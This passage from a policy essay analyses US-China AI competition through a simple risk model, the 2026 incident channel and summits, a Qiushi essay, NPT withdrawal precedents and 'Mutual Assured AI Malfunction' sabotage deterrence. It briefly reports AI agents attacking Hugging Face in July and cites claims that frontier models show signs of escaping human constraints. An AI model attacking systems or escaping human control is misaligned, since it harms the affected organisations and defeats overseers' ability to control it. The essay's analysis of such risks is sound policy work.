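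All of these are above 7%, but Hubinger's 10% and Hinton's lower figure are well below 35%. Two officials could therefore agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about racing, because one thinks winning would bring a few good years for exporters and the other thinks it would bring permanent dominance. The estimates also don't quite measure p, which is the risk that racing adds. They cover AI catastrophes under whatever policies the world adopts, including accidents by careful developers.

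### The fear that the other side will cheat

The rule's biggest gap is that it assumes the rival holds back. To allow for a rival that races too, suppose that coming second means a loss of 5, that each side has an even chance of winning if both race, and that p is the same whether one side races or both do. The other values stay at 4, 3 and 10.

With p at 10%, each state gets 3 if both hold back and only 2.6 if it races alone, so neither wants to cheat as long as it expects the other to hold back. But a state that holds back while its rival secretly races gets −5.5 on average, compared with −1.45 if both race. A state therefore does better by racing if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that its rival is racing.

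| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | A state races if it puts the chance of the rival cheating above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 73% |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to. When p is below 7%, the same numbers give a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat even if it were certain that the other wouldn't. Bengio's case for a treaty is much stronger in a stag hunt, because inspections could then supply most of the missing trust. They would only have to bring suspicion below the figure in the table, which wouldn't require catching every violation.

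If a state is sure that its rival is racing to develop AI, it does better by racing too unless an AI system is certain to escape human control, because such a system would harm both countries whichever one built it. This is the most defensible form of the argument that stopping alone is pointless, but it doesn't apply if both states stop.

The rule also assumes that a country has a single set of values. A president with two years left in office may care more about being ahead than about a disaster in 2035, and a company's shareholders get much of W while the public bears most of L. Agreements also last for years, so a government that cheats today gives up the benefits of restraint later. This makes cooperation easier than it would be in a single round.

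### The agreement of 25 September 2026

The best evidence of what the two governments will accept is what they agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

At first, Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and Chinese state-backed media accused Dario Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But at trade consultations in New York just before the visit, officials from both countries discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid and constructive. Those talks are presumably why both governments then promised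 a "next" exchange.

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The White House published its account on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
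| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. This is probably harmless, because Trump uses the term for AI in general. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not superintelligent in the usual sense, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about a similar attack could say that the American text didn't cover it.

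More seriously, neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. As late as 17 November, the public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

China has refused military communication with the United States during past disputes. In August 2022 it cancelled several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that treats communication as a favour will tend to withdraw it in a crisis, when the other side needs it most. At the September summit, the two sides addressed part of this problem by also agreeing to sign a memorandum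 on crisis communications between their armed forces (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

The incident channel is worth having, but it is weak evidence that either government would accept limits. Sharing warnings does not reduce either side's chance of winning, so two governments that intend to race can still agree to it, much as Washington and Moscow agreed to the hotline in 1963. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That seems a fair description of the summit, which did nothing about the AI race itself.

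### What the November meeting added

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help prepare for a treaty, because two governments can't agree on a limit if they measure danger differently.

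Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

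Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

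The new promise would be very hard to check. Neither government can see whether the other's officers consider a target proposed by an AI system for ten minutes or approve it in two seconds. The promise would also require little of armed forces that want to keep command anyway. But it does state a rule about what AI may do, which the September texts did not.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In May, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with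 Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

By the start of December 2026, Trump and Xi had agreed to warn each other, to talk and to keep humans in military decisions, but not to limit what AI anyone may train. They are due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they have tariffs and an expiring trade truce to settle.

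### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026; roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no single country can manage such risks.

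Most of that matches Bengio's views. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to a post by jacquesthibs. The post also gives two reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

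*Qiushi* had begun moving in this direction by July, when its website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). Zhong discussed the attack on Hugging Face and cited both Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of losing control completely and Yann LeCun's doubts. He blamed the American preference for markets over safety and concluded that countries must by no means refuse to develop AI. The warning in the November essay is stronger and covers frontier models in general.

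The essay's remedies are much milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but would let each country choose how to regulate it. Because agreement among the great powers is unlikely soon, the essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. *Qiushi* republished this part on 27 November as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026).

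Those projects would do some good, but none would slow the development of a dangerous model. The essay blames the shortage of trust on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, clearly meaning the United States. The party's journal now publicly accepts that, in the rule's terms, p and L could be large, but it has not concluded that China should race less.

Chinese companies don't seem to have concluded that either. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The essay is still useful to anyone negotiating with Beijing, because Chinese officials who might have worried a few months earlier about sounding like American doomsayers can now quote the party's own journal when they raise the danger of losing control of AI.

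### Parity and mutual vulnerability

The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on strategic arms in 1969, when the Soviet missile force had roughly caught up. By then each could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack, so another thousand missiles would not have given either side a victory. In the rule's terms, W had fallen so low that it was hardly worth pursuing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 protected each side's ability to retaliate by restricting missile defences, which kept both populations vulnerable.

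Trump puts the American lead over China in AI at about a year, according to Mills, but Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, argues that the gap keeps narrowing. Zhou cites the Chinese model Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking. A smaller gap makes racing less attractive. In the example above, a race between equals has an average result of −0.5 even if nobody loses control of AI, because each side is as likely to come second as to win.

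In the model by Stafford and colleagues, however, the danger is especially high when competitors are nearly level. The two governments may therefore have the most reason to negotiate just when their companies are taking the biggest risks. Near-parity also won't persuade either government to negotiate if each believes that it will soon pull ahead.

The two countries may already both be vulnerable to loss of control, since an AI system that nobody could stop would not be confined to one country. But the danger from nuclear weapons was obvious. Leaders on both sides had watched films of hydrogen bomb tests, and no serious adviser told them that the bombs might not work. An American president can call the danger from AI a hoax and find a Turing Award winner who shares some of his doubts. A treaty that depends on both sides believing in the danger is therefore fragile, and another incident like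 the one in July would probably strengthen it more than better drafting would.

### Leaving a treaty, and who enforces it

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium records. North Korea then announced that it would withdraw from the treaty, but suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003.

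The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea gave one day's notice in 2003, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. China did not want North Korea to collapse, and the United States wanted to avoid a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

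North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a worrying precedent for AI, because it built up its skills and facilities as a member and kept them when it left. It still took almost four years after withdrawing to test a weapon. A state that left an AI agreement but kept its chips might need only a few months. If it began a four-month training run on the day it gave three months' notice, it would finish a month after the agreement stopped binding it. The withdrawal clause in MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it.

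The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers more encouraging evidence. North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal, although more than 180 others could have left on three months' notice. Most members stay because they don't want nuclear weapons, or don't want their neighbours to have them, so they need little enforcement. The United States and China both want advanced AI very much, so limits on it would probably need more.

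The Security Council couldn't punish the United States or China for cheating, since both have a veto. Between powers that large, the usual penalty is that the other side stops complying too. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after it first publicly accused Russia of a violation. Relying on that penalty was tolerable for missiles, because a few dozen illegal ones did not give Russia a decisive advantage. It would be much less tolerable for AI if a single secret training run could give one side a permanent advantage, since the other side might already have lost by the time it stopped complying.

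Trade restrictions are a milder way to enforce an agreement. The United States controls most advanced chips, and China can restrict rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. But both governments have already used much of this leverage in their trade dispute, so they have little left to threaten. Washington could still promise to relax its chip controls if China kept an AI agreement. That offer may lose value as Chinese companies try to build their own chips. Bessent says they have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy.

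### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think rival states could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a great power would sabotage any rival's project that threatened to produce an AI capable of dominating it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

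A state would start with spying and covert sabotage against a rival's AI project, such as corrupting a training run. It could go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that because every government knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance. To keep the threat stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want non-proliferation measures, such as tracking chips and guarding model weights, so their plan still includes some controls.

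The rule helps show when deterrence by sabotage could work. With W at 4, L at 10 and p at 5%, racing alone is worth 3.3, slightly more than restraint. If a wrecked project costs its owner 2, a 6% chance of successful sabotage is enough to make restraint the better choice. But if winning is worth 10, racing alone is worth 9, and the chance of successful sabotage has to exceed 55%. A small chance of sabotage can therefore deter a government when little is at stake, but sabotage has to be much more reliable in the case this deterrence is meant for, where a government expects the winner to rule the world.

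Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction required a state to respond to an attack that everyone could see, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires it to attack first, in peacetime, because of what its spies believe about a computer program. A government that bombed a nuclear-armed rival's data centre on that basis would be taking an extraordinary risk, so the rival might reasonably doubt the threat. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat, but it might set a company with good backups back only a few weeks.

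In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments spying on their rivals might miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needs no conspicuous new data centre, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. MIRI's David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), wants clearer red lines, set earlier in AI development, because AI might improve too fast for anyone to react once it starts improving itself.

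Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect clarity. They have a point, since nuclear powers also had considerable doubt about what would start a war. However, governments could count missiles in silos from space, whereas with AI they are unsure whether a dangerous system exists at all.

MAIM doesn't require rivals to trust each other, but it still requires verification. A state that wants to sabotage only dangerous projects needs to know what its rival is training, just as treaty inspectors would, but it has to find out without access to the rival's facilities. The threat of sabotage would also give the rival a strong reason to hide its work in smaller or more deeply buried sites, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

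The incident channel would be even more valuable if two governments expected sabotage, because each would be likely to read any unexplained failure in a data centre as an attack. An accident like the one in July would look like the covert sabotage that MAIM predicts, and would need a believable explanation within hours.
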